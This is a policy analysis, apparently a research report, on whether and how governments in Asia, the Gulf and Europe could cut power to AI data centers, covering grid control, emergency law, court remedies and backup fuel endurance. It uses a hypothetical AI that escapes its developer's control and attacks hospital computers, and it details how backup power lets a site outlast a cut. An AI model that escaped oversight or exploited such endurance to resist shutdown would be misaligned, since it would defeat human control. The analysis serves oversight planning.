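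These cuts show how quickly a central dispatcher can remove load when it doesn't have to notify anyone. They are weak evidence about data centers because it is unclear how many lost grid power or whether any of their computers stopped.

Disconnecting one large AI site should be easier than imposing rotating blackouts across Seoul. KEPCO generally supplies customers above 10 MW at 154 kilovolts, so a big data center has its own connection at a substation. The Korea Power Exchange would give the instruction and KEPCO's staff would open the breakers. There would be little to disconnect for now, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy knew of no major AI data center operating in South Korea.

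The government is also restricting new connections, mostly because data centers are concentrated in the Seoul region while much of the power comes from plants on distant coasts. Since 2023 KEPCO has been able to refuse a new customer of 5 MW or more if the connection would make the grid less reliable. A law that took effect in June 2024 requires new users of 10 MW or more to pass an assessment of their impact on the grid. Officials have used these rules to push developers toward the south, where there is more spare power.

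### Taiwan

Taipower, Taiwan's state utility, owns the grid, dispatches it and sells most of the electricity, so an order to cut off a data center would not have to pass between companies. In May 2021 it imposed rolling blackouts twice in one week after failures at a large power plant in the south. As in Korea, it cut off groups of customers in turn, each for less than an hour.

In August 2024 Taipower stopped approving data centers larger than 5 MW in northern Taiwan, from Taoyuan to Taipei, because the region used more power than it generated. The utility could impose this limit quickly because it controls grid connections. The limit does not apply to central or southern Taiwan.

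Cutting power to a whole district would be riskier in Taiwan than almost anywhere else. The island's factories make and package most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can ruin wafers that have been in production for months. So Taipower would have good reason to disconnect only the data center, at its own breaker.

### Singapore's allocation of capacity

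Singapore stopped accepting new data centers in 2019. The city-state has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas, and data centers already used about 7 percent of that electricity. The halt did not affect existing sites.

When Singapore's government lifted the halt in 2022, it set a fixed amount of capacity and invited companies to compete for it, rather than approving applications one by one as it had before. In the first round, in 2023, two agencies responsible for investment and digital infrastructure gave about 80 MW to four applicants: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. They judged the proposals on energy efficiency and on benefits to the country's economy. A later round offers at least 200 MW, with more for projects that bring new sources of green energy.

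Singapore's selection process gives officials more discretion than Ireland's connection policy, under which any developer that meets the published conditions can apply, because Singapore can choose between qualified companies. It could also require the companies it selects to install a remote switch between their batteries and their servers, which would be far cheaper to include in the design than to add later. So far its criteria concern energy and the economy, and they don't require such a switch.

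Singapore's Energy Market Authority (EMA) licenses and regulates electricity companies, as the CRU does in Ireland, but unusually it also runs the grid's control room. Its dispatchers can instruct power plants and SP Group, which owns the high-voltage and local lines, and can have customers disconnected to prevent a grid collapse. In September 2018, generator failures triggered automatic load shedding that cut off about 147,000 customers, and the operators restored power to all of them within 40 minutes.

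Only one agency and one grid company would need to act, so Singapore could probably disconnect a named site within minutes of a lawful order. Keeping power on for everything else in the building would be harder. A single building can have dozens of tenants, and many of the city's data centers serve banks and other companies across Southeast Asia.

### Malaysia's Johor cluster

Singapore's halt helped send developers to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The Nusajaya campus alone has 473 MW of IT power, more than twice what Singapore is offering in its latest round. Tenaga Nasional owns the grid in Johor, so a large site there should be as easy to disconnect as a similar one in Singapore.

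Tenaga has a lot of experience cutting power to computers. It regularly raids premises that steal electricity for cryptocurrency mining, and has found thousands of them since 2020. But these were small, illegal sites that the utility had good reason to close, while the Johor campuses are among its most important new customers. Johor's state government rejects some new data centers, mainly to protect water and power supplies, but still tries to attract the rest.

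### Stargate UAE

Abu Dhabi's government controls the grid through TAQA and the gas supply through ADNOC, the national oil company. The government also has close ties to the owner of the largest planned AI campus outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is building it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

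The plan is for 5 GW in all. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. The National (2025) reported that the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala promised the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2026, Reuters still described it as due that year.

Stargate UAE was probably not running by late November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November, lists the site as under construction, and Epoch AI's satellite view shows two partly built data halls with no IT power. Cutting power to the site today would therefore stop almost no AI computing. All the UAE's operating data centers together had 476 MW of capacity, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

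Epoch AI projects 1,000 MW of IT power and about 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. That would match the total for all of China at the end of 2025 implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The projection depends on the United States allowing the chip exports. Reported agreements let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, so to reach the projected total with two years of purchases, the chips would have to average ten H100-equivalents each.

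#### On-site generation

When the two governments announced the campus in 2025, they said nuclear, solar and gas power would supply it. The nuclear share has to come over the grid, because the Barakah plant is more than 200 km from the site. It is unclear how much of the gas and solar capacity will be on site. An on-site gas plant would need a pipeline, and ADNOC could stop the gas. The state could therefore cut off both the grid supply and the gas, but it would have to order each cutoff.

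The war with Iran is making the campus harder to switch off. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. Reuters' sources expect the rest of the project to become a network of sites around the country, some possibly underground, with extra backup power and cooling. Each of these protections against missiles would also help keep the computers running during a deliberate power cut.

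Dispersal has one advantage for the grid's dispatchers. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, points out. For a sudden loss of 5 GW on a 50-hertz grid with 25 GVA of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the formula for the rate of rise gives:

$$\frac{5 \times 50}{2 \times 4 \times 25} = 1.25 \text{ hertz per second}$$

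Cutting power to a 5 GW campus all at once could trip power plants and cause a blackout, so dispatchers would have to cut it in steps. This is simpler if the campus consists of ten separate 500 MW sites, but dispatchers would then need a list of all ten, with the breakers and backup power equipment at each.

#### What the Americans want from it

The US government treats the UAE campus as part of its foreign policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents it as the product of a partnership between the two governments. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed, in return for Nvidia's chips, to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. American forces are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, next to the site.

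The UAE could physically cut the power without American consent, but it would risk losing its supply of chips. OpenAI would lose capacity it had planned on. Abu Dhabi might also lose money. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An Emirati minister who wanted to stop an OpenAI model would probably talk to the US government before ordering a power cut.

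A request from Washington would face fewer obstacles. American officials might first order OpenAI, an American company, to stop its work at the site. The machines would keep running, and G42, which probably owns the chips, could use them for something else. If the Americans didn't trust G42, they would need the Emirati government's help to cut the power, which would stop G42's work as well. Sheikh Tahnoun has a role in both that government and G42.

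Emirati authorities have been willing to cut power to smaller computing operations in which the national security adviser has no stake. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's agriculture authority banned cryptocurrency mining on farms, where electricity is subsidized. Violators face fines of 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) and disconnection.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince chairs, owns most of the Saudi Electricity Company. The fund also backs Humain, which plans more than 6 GW of AI data centers in the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The state oil company, Aramco, supplies much of the fuel for the country's power plants.

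With this much control, the government may not need to cut off grid power. It could tell Humain's managers to have their staff turn off the servers and generators together. Cutting grid power would be the fallback if the managers refused or if an AI system had taken over the controls.

The same ownership gives the government a strong financial reason to wait. A long shutdown would reduce the value of the fund's own data centers and leave its electricity company without a large customer. Humain is also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, who would be less likely to fund sites that the state had just switched off. Ireland's grid operator has no such stake in the data centers it supplies, though it would need a much firmer legal basis to disconnect one.

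## Which governments may order a cut when the grid is not short of power

Suppose a minister has evidence that an AI system in a 100 MW data center has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into hospital computers. The minister phones the transmission operator and tells it to disconnect the data center, although the grid has plenty of electricity to spare. The operator's lawyer asks which law allows the order.

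Whether a government may order a cut when the grid has enough power depends mostly on how its laws define an emergency. Electricity laws nearly always define one as a shortage or a threat to the grid, so they rarely allow such an order. Public-safety laws are more likely to allow it because they cover danger to people, and an AI's attack on hospitals could well qualify. If the AI were still in training and officials only feared what it might do later, the order would probably be unlawful under most laws of both kinds.

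### China

Chinese electricity law would not support an order to cut power to a data center when the grid is not short. Article 29 of the Electricity Law requires suppliers to provide uninterrupted power while the system is working normally. After giving notice, they may interrupt it for reasons such as repairs, lawful rationing or a customer's illegal use of electricity. Article 53 of the Energy Law, in force since 1 January 2025, gives governments broader emergency powers. They can take over the dispatch of energy and decide who gets it first, but only when supply is seriously short or has broken down.

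China's Emergency Response Law, as revised in 2024, doesn't require a power shortage. It covers four classes of sudden events that may seriously harm society: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. In a public security incident, Article 74 lets the government in charge of the response control the supply of electricity, fuel and water in a specified area. This is probably the closest any Chinese law comes to authorizing the minister's order.

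However, an attack on hospital computers might not count as a public security incident. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 classifies cybersecurity incidents as accidents, which come under Article 73. That article lets the government ban the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that could make the harm worse, but it mentions the electricity supply only as something to repair. Officials could lawfully close the data center and argue that cutting its power was a way to enforce the closure. Under either article, the order would come from a government at county level or above, not from a single minister. That government would have to start an emergency response but would not need to declare a state of emergency.

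The clearest rule on cutting off a named company is Article 70 of the Work Safety Law, which deals with industrial accidents. If a business with a major safety hazard ignores an order to stop work and an accident is a real danger, the safety regulator can tell the power company in writing to cut the business's supply. The regulator must give the business 24 hours' notice unless the danger is urgent. The law is meant for mines and chemical plants, and an AI that attacks hospitals is not a workplace hazard. But if inspectors found a serious fire risk in the data center's battery room and the owner refused to stop work, the regulator could have the power cut for that reason.

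Authorities could instead use the Cybersecurity Law, which allows them, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict network communications in a specified area to deal with a major public security incident. This would leave the computers running but could stop the attack on the hospitals if the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

A clear instruction from the top of the Communist Party would probably matter more than any of these articles. The heads of the two big grid companies owe their jobs to the central leadership and would be unlikely to refuse on legal grounds. Power companies also helped close Sichuan's cryptocurrency mines when there was no power shortage. The law matters more when a junior official gives the order. If a county chief told the grid company to disconnect a data center that the province had promoted, the company's managers could cite Article 29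 and wait for instructions from more senior officials.

### Japan, Singapore and the Gulf

Japan's government cannot use Article 34 without a shortage. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act fits the test case better. Section 23 lets the minister direct any person or organization to take measures against a threat to computers if there is a serious and imminent threat to essential services, national security or public safety. Hospitals provide an essential service, so the minister could probably direct the data center's operator to shut down the AI, and perhaps direct SP Group to open the breaker. Section 23 might not cover an AI in training that had attacked nothing.

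The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi can make law by decree. If no existing law allowed a cut, they could issue a new law the same day, so legal limits would delay a cut there less than in any of the European countries.

### Ireland

An Irish minister would probably have no lawful way to give the order that night. EirGrid can disconnect customers to protect the grid, and the CRU can give directions to the companies it regulates, but both have these powers for purposes connected with the electricity system. No Irish electricity law seems to let a minister disconnect a named customer for any other reason.

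Ireland also has no general civil emergencies law like Britain's. Its framework for coordinating the response to major emergencies is administrative guidance, which doesn't give ministers new powers. Article 28.3.3° of the constitution protects emergency laws from most constitutional challenges, but only in time of war or armed rebellion. The Fuels (Control of Supplies) Acts let the government control the supply of fuels when the common good urgently requires it. They were a response to the risk of oil shortages, but officials might be able to use them to help stop diesel deliveries to a data center's generators.

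The police could act if they suspected a crime. Breaking into hospital computers is an offense under a 2017 law on attacks against information systems, and a District Court judge can issue a warrant to search premises and seize or operate computers there. Officers with a warrant could take control of the servers involved at the data center. This would be more selective than a power cut and would work even if the data center had backup power, but the officers would need to know which servers were involved and have someone on site who could isolate them.

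The government could also ask parliament for a new law. In March 2020 both houses passed legislation granting the main public-health powers for the Covid-19 pandemic in two days, and the president signed it on the second. A bill to shut down one data center might pass just as quickly if the danger were obvious. The bill would have to respect the constitution's protection of property, and a law aimed at one company would be more open to challenge than one that set general conditions.

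### Germany

Germany's Energy Security Act, which dates from the 1970s oil crisis, is the basis for an ordinance that lets a "load distributor" tell power companies whom to supply and customers how much electricity they may use. The Federal Network Agency, the country's energy regulator, has this role when the problem goes beyond one region, and the states have it otherwise. In a severe shortage, the agency could therefore order that a particular data center get no power.

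The load distributor has these powers only after the federal government establishes that the energy supply is directly endangered or disrupted, and that market measures can't fix the problem in time or at reasonable cost. The government could not honestly establish this when electricity is plentiful, so a federal minister who phoned the agency about the hospital attack would have no right to an order.

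State police law might work instead. Germany's 16 states have laws that let the police and public-order authorities take necessary measures against a specific danger to public safety. In Hesse, where Frankfurt's data centers are located, this general power is in section 11 of the state's public security law. The danger can come from any source, including a computer, and nobody has to declare an emergency.

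The authorities would normally have to act against whoever was responsible for the danger, including the owner of a dangerous object, even one who had done nothing wrong. They would first order the data center's operator to switch off the AI. They could give orders to an uninvolved company, such as the local grid operator, only if the danger was serious and immediate and they could not stop it in time by other means. In the test case they might be able to show this within an hour, for instance if the data center's staff did not answer the phone or had lost control of their systems.

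An AI still in training would be much harder to stop this way. The authorities would need facts showing that harm was sufficiently likely in this case. Test results showing that the system had tried to break out of the data center might be enough, but a general argument that very capable AI is dangerous would probably fail.

### France

France's load-shedding rules don't provide for a cut when the grid is healthy. A ministerial order of 1990 sets out how operators shed load when the grid is in danger and lets prefects, the state's representatives in each département, list priority users.

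Article L. 143-4 of the Energy Code might also allow a cut. It lets the energy minister take temporary safeguard measures in three situations: a serious crisis in the energy market, a threat to the safety of electrical networks and installations, or a risk to the safety of people. The third doesn't mention a shortage, so read literally, it would let the minister order RTE, the transmission operator, to disconnect a data center whose AI was endangering patients. A court might instead limit it to dangers that come from the electricity system itself. The article's only example of a measure, granting or suspending permits for power plants, supports this narrower reading.

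A prefect has a broader power under Article L. 2215-1 of the code that governs local authorities. In an urgent case, when ordinary means available to the prefect can't protect public safety, the prefect can requisition any property or service and order any useful measures until the danger has passed. The order must give reasons. A single order could require RTE's staff to open the breaker and the data center's staff to turn off the generators.

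French courts also accept that a government may exceed its normal powers in exceptional circumstances. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, the prime minister had the social network TikTok blocked there for two weeks. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block while it was in force. In April 2025 it ruled that the block had been unlawful, because the government had set no time limit and had not tried milder measures first. But it accepted that a government could interrupt such a service temporarily if this was essential and no milder measure would work. The courts might treat a power cut to a data center similarly, and a ruling against the government could come months after the cut.

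### EU law

The EU's 2019 regulation on risk preparedness requires each member state to plan for electricity crises. It defines a crisis as a situation in which there is a significant electricity shortage or customers cannot be supplied. Even in a crisis, a government may use measures that override the market only as a last resort. The regulation therefore does not support a minister who orders a cut when the grid is not short of power. It might not prevent the cut either, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

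The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act directly against dangerous AI, but gives it no authority over grid operators. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company behind a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies began to apply on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

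Withdrawing a model under the Act only keeps it off the market, so a company could stop offering it to customers while its own researchers kept running it on the same chips. National authorities can also order the recall of a dangerous AI system, which includes disabling its use. But the Act largely exempts models still in development, so it would do little to stop a training run.

The AI Act could still help indirectly by providing evidence. If the Commission had already concluded that a model posed a serious risk to the public, authorities in Hesse could more easily show a specific danger under police law. An evaluation would take weeks or months, so it would have to be finished before the emergency.

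### Britain

Britain has three laws that a minister might try to use. The Energy Act 1976 lets the government take broad powers over the production, supply and use of electricity through an Order in Council, which the King makes on ministers' advice. This requires an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, so the government couldn't do it when the grid is well supplied. The Act also allows orders to conserve energy without an emergency, and Britain uses this power to limit heating in most workplaces to 19°C. But a minister who used it to stop one data center when electricity was plentiful would have trouble convincing a judge that the purpose was to save energy.

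The Electricity Act 1989 comes closer to allowing such a cut. Section 96 lets the minister, after consulting a licensed electricity company, direct it to do a particular thing to mitigate a civil emergency. Parliament doesn't have to approve the direction, and the minister can keep it secret for national security. But the Act defines a civil emergency as an emergency that is likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The minister could therefore use section 96 if the AI were breaking into substations, but probably not if it were breaking into hospitals.

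The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would probably cover the hospital attack. Part 2 lets the King make emergency regulations by Order in Council. A senior minister can make them instead if arranging an order would cause serious delay. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by causing deaths or disrupting health services. The emergency must have occurred, be under way or be imminent. The regulations must also be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing laws must be insufficient or too slow.

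Such regulations can make almost any provision that an Act of Parliament could. The government could use them to order the transmission owner to open the breaker and to forbid the data center's staff to start the generators. They lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. No government is known to have used Part 2, so officials would have to draft the regulations during an attack with no earlier ones to work from. An AI still in training would count as an emergency only if serious harm was about to happen.

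### Britain's proposed shutdown power

Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill appears to be the most detailed proposal for an AI-specific shutdown power outside the United States. It would have let the government create the power by regulations. Eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents sponsored it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

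To order a shutdown, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a regulated computer system
- an AI system in a data center had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning that it was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life

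A broad attack on hospitals should meet this test. But the amendment covered only AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An AI that escaped during training, before its release, might not have counted, even though the amendment would also have required reports every six months on risks such as AI escaping human oversight.

The amendment also covered practical problems that the older laws do not address. Operators of AI data centers would have had to install equipment to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure communication channel to the minister and hold regular drills. Regulations under the equipment rule could have required switches between the batteries and the servers. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting the site.

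The order would have gone to the data center rather than the grid. The regulations could have let officials close the premises, turn off systems or take any other action needed to control the risk if they believed an operator was breaking the rules or about to. Those actions might have included asking the transmission owner to open the breaker.

The House of Commons debated this and many other amendments on 16 June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, mentioned the US government's decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Her example concerned Britain's dependence on American technology, but it also shows that a developer's home government can cut off users abroad without interrupting a data center's power.

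MPs did not add the shutdown power to the bill. In September, members of the House of Lords called for the same kind of emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere (BBC report relayed by Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

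This is a good argument against using a British shutdown to control AI worldwide, since Britain has only a small share of the world's AI chips. It is weaker in the test case, where the machines attacking the hospitals are in Britain. Shutting them down would stop part of the attack even if other copies existed abroad, and might give the hospitals time to disconnect their systems.

### What remains in the British bill

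The bill may still give ministers a limited shutdown power. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, ministers could direct regulated organizations to take necessary and proportionate action against threats to national security. The bill would regulate data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. A minister could perhaps order an operator to turn off a system that was attacking hospitals.

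It is unclear whether a direction could go that far. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to make organizations remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The proposal suggests that the original list of permitted requirements did not plainly cover disabling equipment. Even if it did, the data center's operator would have to carry out the direction, so it would fail if the operator refused or had lost control of the building.

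The government added other AI measures in October. An amendment dated the 19th is meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer if a British energy company or data center used its model. Smith criticizes the clause but doesn't mention a power to shut anything down. Inspections could still give a minister the evidence that the Civil Contingencies Act requires.

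The bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Court challenges and compensation

In all five countries below, the owner could go to court, but the data center would normally stay disconnected until a judge intervened.

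| Country | Where the owner could go | How quickly a judge could restore power | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | a higher authority or an administrative court | no fixed deadline; the order normally stays in force during the case | for losses from energy-emergency measures and requisitioned property; limited if officials closed the site unlawfully |
| Ireland | High Court | within hours in an urgent case | no special scheme; perhaps damages from EirGrid for breach of contract |
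| Germany | administrative court | within days, or sooner in an urgent case | usually none for whoever is responsible for the danger; available to uninvolved parties |
| France | administrative court | 48 hours in the fastest procedure | none under Article L. 143-4; payment for requisitioned services |
| Britain | High Court | within hours in an urgent case | depends on the emergency regulations |

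A data center owner in Ireland would have the best chance of getting electricity back quickly, because EirGrid's lawyers would have to identify a legal authority for the order, and there may not be one. A judge might still hesitate to reconnect an AI that was attacking hospitals. In France or Germany, the argument would be more about proportionality. The owner could argue that disconnecting the servers from the internet would have been enough, and the government would have to explain why it wasn't.

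Chinese courts would give the owner less protection. They can't hear cases about "acts of state" in areas such as defense and foreign affairs, and judges would be very unlikely to overrule a decision by the central leadership. If a court did find that officials had closed the business unlawfully, the State Compensation Law would cover necessary running costs during the closure but not lost profits. The grid company could also owe compensation under Article 59 of the Electricity Law if it cut the power without notice.

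German law could treat a data center harshly even if it only rents space to an AI company, because the authorities can hold the owner of dangerous equipment responsible for it without proving fault. But a landlord that owned the building and the power supply, and not the servers, would have a good argument for counting as uninvolved. Other tenants whose websites and databases also went down would have a stronger argument than the landlord.

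Compensation would probably not deter a government that believed lives were at risk. Under the assumptions in the Japanese example, a week without power would cost the 100 MW site about $20 million in income. A grid company might worry more about that sum, because it could face the claim itself if the minister's order turned out to be unlawful. Before cutting the power, its managers would have good reason to ask for the order in writing and a promise that the state would cover any damages.

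## How long data centers keep running after the grid is cut

After a dispatcher disconnects a data center with full backup power, its batteries and diesel generators can keep the computers running until the fuel runs out. Without fuel deliveries, most large sites could probably last between half a day and three days. A gas plant or a private line to a wind farm can keep a site running longer. The owner can use this time to move work to another site.

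### Batteries and generators

The batteries only have to last until the generators take over. That happens within seconds, according to Mansfield Energy's *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability* (2025), although dozens of generators at a large site may need a minute or more to synchronize and share the load. Designers allow extra battery time in case an engine fails to start on the first attempt. Engineers usually cite 15 minutes as the minimum battery time under China's data center design code, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *GB 50174-2017* (2017), for class A (the highest class) sites with backup generators.

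Caterpillar's *Data Center upgrades energy solution* describes a Shanghai data center with four independent blocks. Each block has 7 MW of servers, 0.5 MW of auxiliary equipment, and 2.5 MW of cooling, lighting and offices. The UPS can supply 7.5 MW, just enough for the servers and the auxiliary equipment, so the main cooling probably stops until the generators start. The block's five 2 MW generators can just supply the full load of 10 MW, so if one broke down, the operator would have to turn off a fifth of the load.

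If someone disabled all five generators before the cut, the batteries would run down within minutes. In a hall packed with AI chips, overheating could stop the computers sooner. But disabling the generators would require people at the site.

Some sites have many generators. The engine maker Cummins supplied 74 for the first phase of an Agricultural Bank of China data center in Horinger, where Huawei also has an AI site (Cummins 2025). If each produces about 2 MW, as the model number suggests, together they can supply nearly 150 MW.

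A few sites also have large batteries, installed to save money. Caixin Global reports that the Chinese AI company SenseTime has an 18 MW storage station at its Shanghai site, which it uses to avoid buying electricity at peak prices. Such a battery might run part of the site for an hour or two after a cut, depending on its size and how full it was.

### Fuel reserves

Under the usual reading of the Chinese code, a class A site needs a 12-hour fuel reserve, or less if a supplier can reliably deliver sooner. The 2008 version, replaced in January 2018, gave a figure of 72 hours. Even the 12-hour reserve is not strictly a legal duty, because the ministry's announcement makes only five clauses mandatory, four of them in the chapter on fire protection and safety, and the requirements for each class are in an appendix. A bank or cloud company may still choose to store enough fuel for several days.

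Europe doesn't seem to have a single rule for how many hours of backup fuel a data center must hold. EN 50600, the main European standard for data centers, has four availability classes and largely leaves owners to set their own fuel reserve based on how long an outage and a fuel delivery might last. Many owners also follow the Tier standard of the Uptime Institute, an American certification company, which requires at least 12 hours of fuel. Commercial operators often advertise 24 to 72 hours.

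### A 100 MW site on diesel

A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. As long as deliveries don't keep up with consumption, the time until the tanks are empty is:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{fuel in the tanks}}{0.27 \times \text{load in kW} - \text{deliveries per hour}}$$

A 100 MW site burns 27,000 liters of fuel an hour, so a 48-hour reserve is about 1.3 million liters. A large tanker truck carries about 36,000 liters, enough for 80 minutes. The table shows what happens to this site after a cut.

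| Situation | Net fuel use per hour | Tanks empty after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 tankers a day | none | never, while the generators hold up |
| 12 tankers a day | 9,000 liters | 6 days |
| no deliveries | 27,000 liters | 2 days |
| no deliveries, half the load off | 13,500 liters | 4 days |
| no deliveries, all but 10 MW off | 2,700 liters | 20 days |

If a government stops the fuel tankers, a data center that keeps everything running will shut down in two days instead of running indefinitely. A blockade works much less well if the owner only cares about one particular system. By cutting its load to a tenth, or 10 MW, the site could run that system for nearly three weeks. At the density of Colossus 2, 10 MW is enough for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. A blockade would therefore end a large training run fairly soon but might not end the use of a finished model.

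The biggest sites depend most on diesel deliveries. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's AI data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, has 169 MW of IT power. Running the computers alone on diesel would take about 45,600 liters an hour, or 30 tankers a day. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that a campus in nearby Huailai has 700 MW of IT capacity in operation. At full load it would need a tanker every 11 minutes, and police could probably stop all of them by parking a car at the gate.

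The price of diesel would not stop an owner from running the generators. At $1.50 a liter, the 100 MW site would spend just under $1 million a day on fuel, and under the assumptions in the Japanese example it would earn about $2.8 million a day. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that war in the Middle East raised diesel prices by up to 80 percent outside the United States. Even after such an increase, the site would earn more than it spent on fuel.

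### Backup in AI training halls

AI training halls may have much less backup power than cloud halls, because a training run can restart from its last saved state, while a cloud customer such as a bank can't lose its database for an hour. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Fairwater AI data center in Atlanta has no on-site generators or UPS systems for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable enough. It expects 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the same year that it could see no diesel generators at the tent-like halls Meta was building quickly. If a dispatcher disconnected a hall without backup power, its AI chips would stop almost at once.

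Chinese developers may be more cautious. Zhao Wenmeng, an engineer at Southern Grid's research institute, told state broadcaster CCTV in July 2026 that AI sites need a more reliable power supply than older data centers. The credit-rating firm Dagong Global (大公国际) warns that a power disturbance during training can waste a great deal of computing and data. There seems to be no public count of how many AI halls in China or Europe have full backup power.

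Many sites probably protect only part of their load. Suppose a 100 MW site has 20 MW of generators, which cover its storage, its network equipment and one hall that serves a finished model to users. Cutting the grid would stop the other 80 MW, used for training, within seconds or minutes. But the saved state of the training run would survive on the protected storage, and the model would keep answering users for as long as the fuel lasted. A report that the site had lost 80 percent of its load could therefore mislead an official into thinking the shutdown was nearly complete.

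### The Iberian blackout and the fire near Heathrow

On 28 April 2025, the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. Equinix and other large operators of ordinary data centers reported that their sites had switched to generators and kept running. The grid companies restored nearly all supply by the next morning, after about 18 hours.

Internet traffic fell much further than computing did, so it is a poor measure of how much computing stopped. Cloudflare, an American company that relays a large share of the world's web traffic, measured a drop of about 90 percent in Portugal and 80 percent in Spain within five hours. The servers were on, but most of their local users couldn't reach them because homes had no power for their routers and many mobile masts ran out of battery.

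The other outage began late on 20 March, when a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. About 67,000 homes and businesses lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day. Several nearby data centers also lost grid power but appear to have kept running with no serious loss of service. The airport had backup power only for essentials such as runway lighting, so it could not operate normally until it had moved its systems to other grid connections. An AI site with only partial backup would likewise be unable to operate normally until it had grid power again.

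Both outages are good evidence that a power cut lasting less than a day will not stop a well-equipped data center. Neither was a hard test of fuel reserves, because a site with 24 hours of diesel could have survived both without a delivery, and nobody was trying to keep tankers away.

### Load tests in Shanghai and northern Hebei

Chinese grid companies have started asking data centers to reduce their grid demand on command. In a test in July 2026, State Grid's Shanghai company had 16 data centers cut their combined demand by up to 97.8 MW within two hours, according to 王 and 李 (2026). The participants included sites run by Alibaba, GDS and China Telecom. The company called it the largest such reduction in any Chinese city so far, and the first to combine three methods at the same time:

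- adjusting flexible equipment such as air conditioning, chilled-water tanks, batteries and some computing (used 13 times)
- switching some or all of a site's load to diesel generators (3 times)
- moving computing work to another region (once)

None of the three methods has to reduce the amount of computing. Suppose three sites each lower their demand on the grid by 10 MW. One cools its servers with water chilled the night before, another starts its generators, and the third sends its work to Xinjiang. Demand on the grid falls by 30 MW, but customers get as much computing as before. 王 and 李 stress that computing tasks ran normally after the switch to diesel. They don't break down the 97.8 MW by method, so it is unclear how much, if any, came from servers doing less work.

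Jibei, State Grid's company for northern Hebei, reportedly ran a similar test. According to *China's Computing Power Electricity Consumption Surges, Driving Computing-Grid Coordination*, in the news digest Daily News, 11 data centers there freed up 100.64 MW, and participating sites can reduce their load within 10 minutes. The digest doesn't explain how they did it, but a reduction that quick could easily have come from generators.

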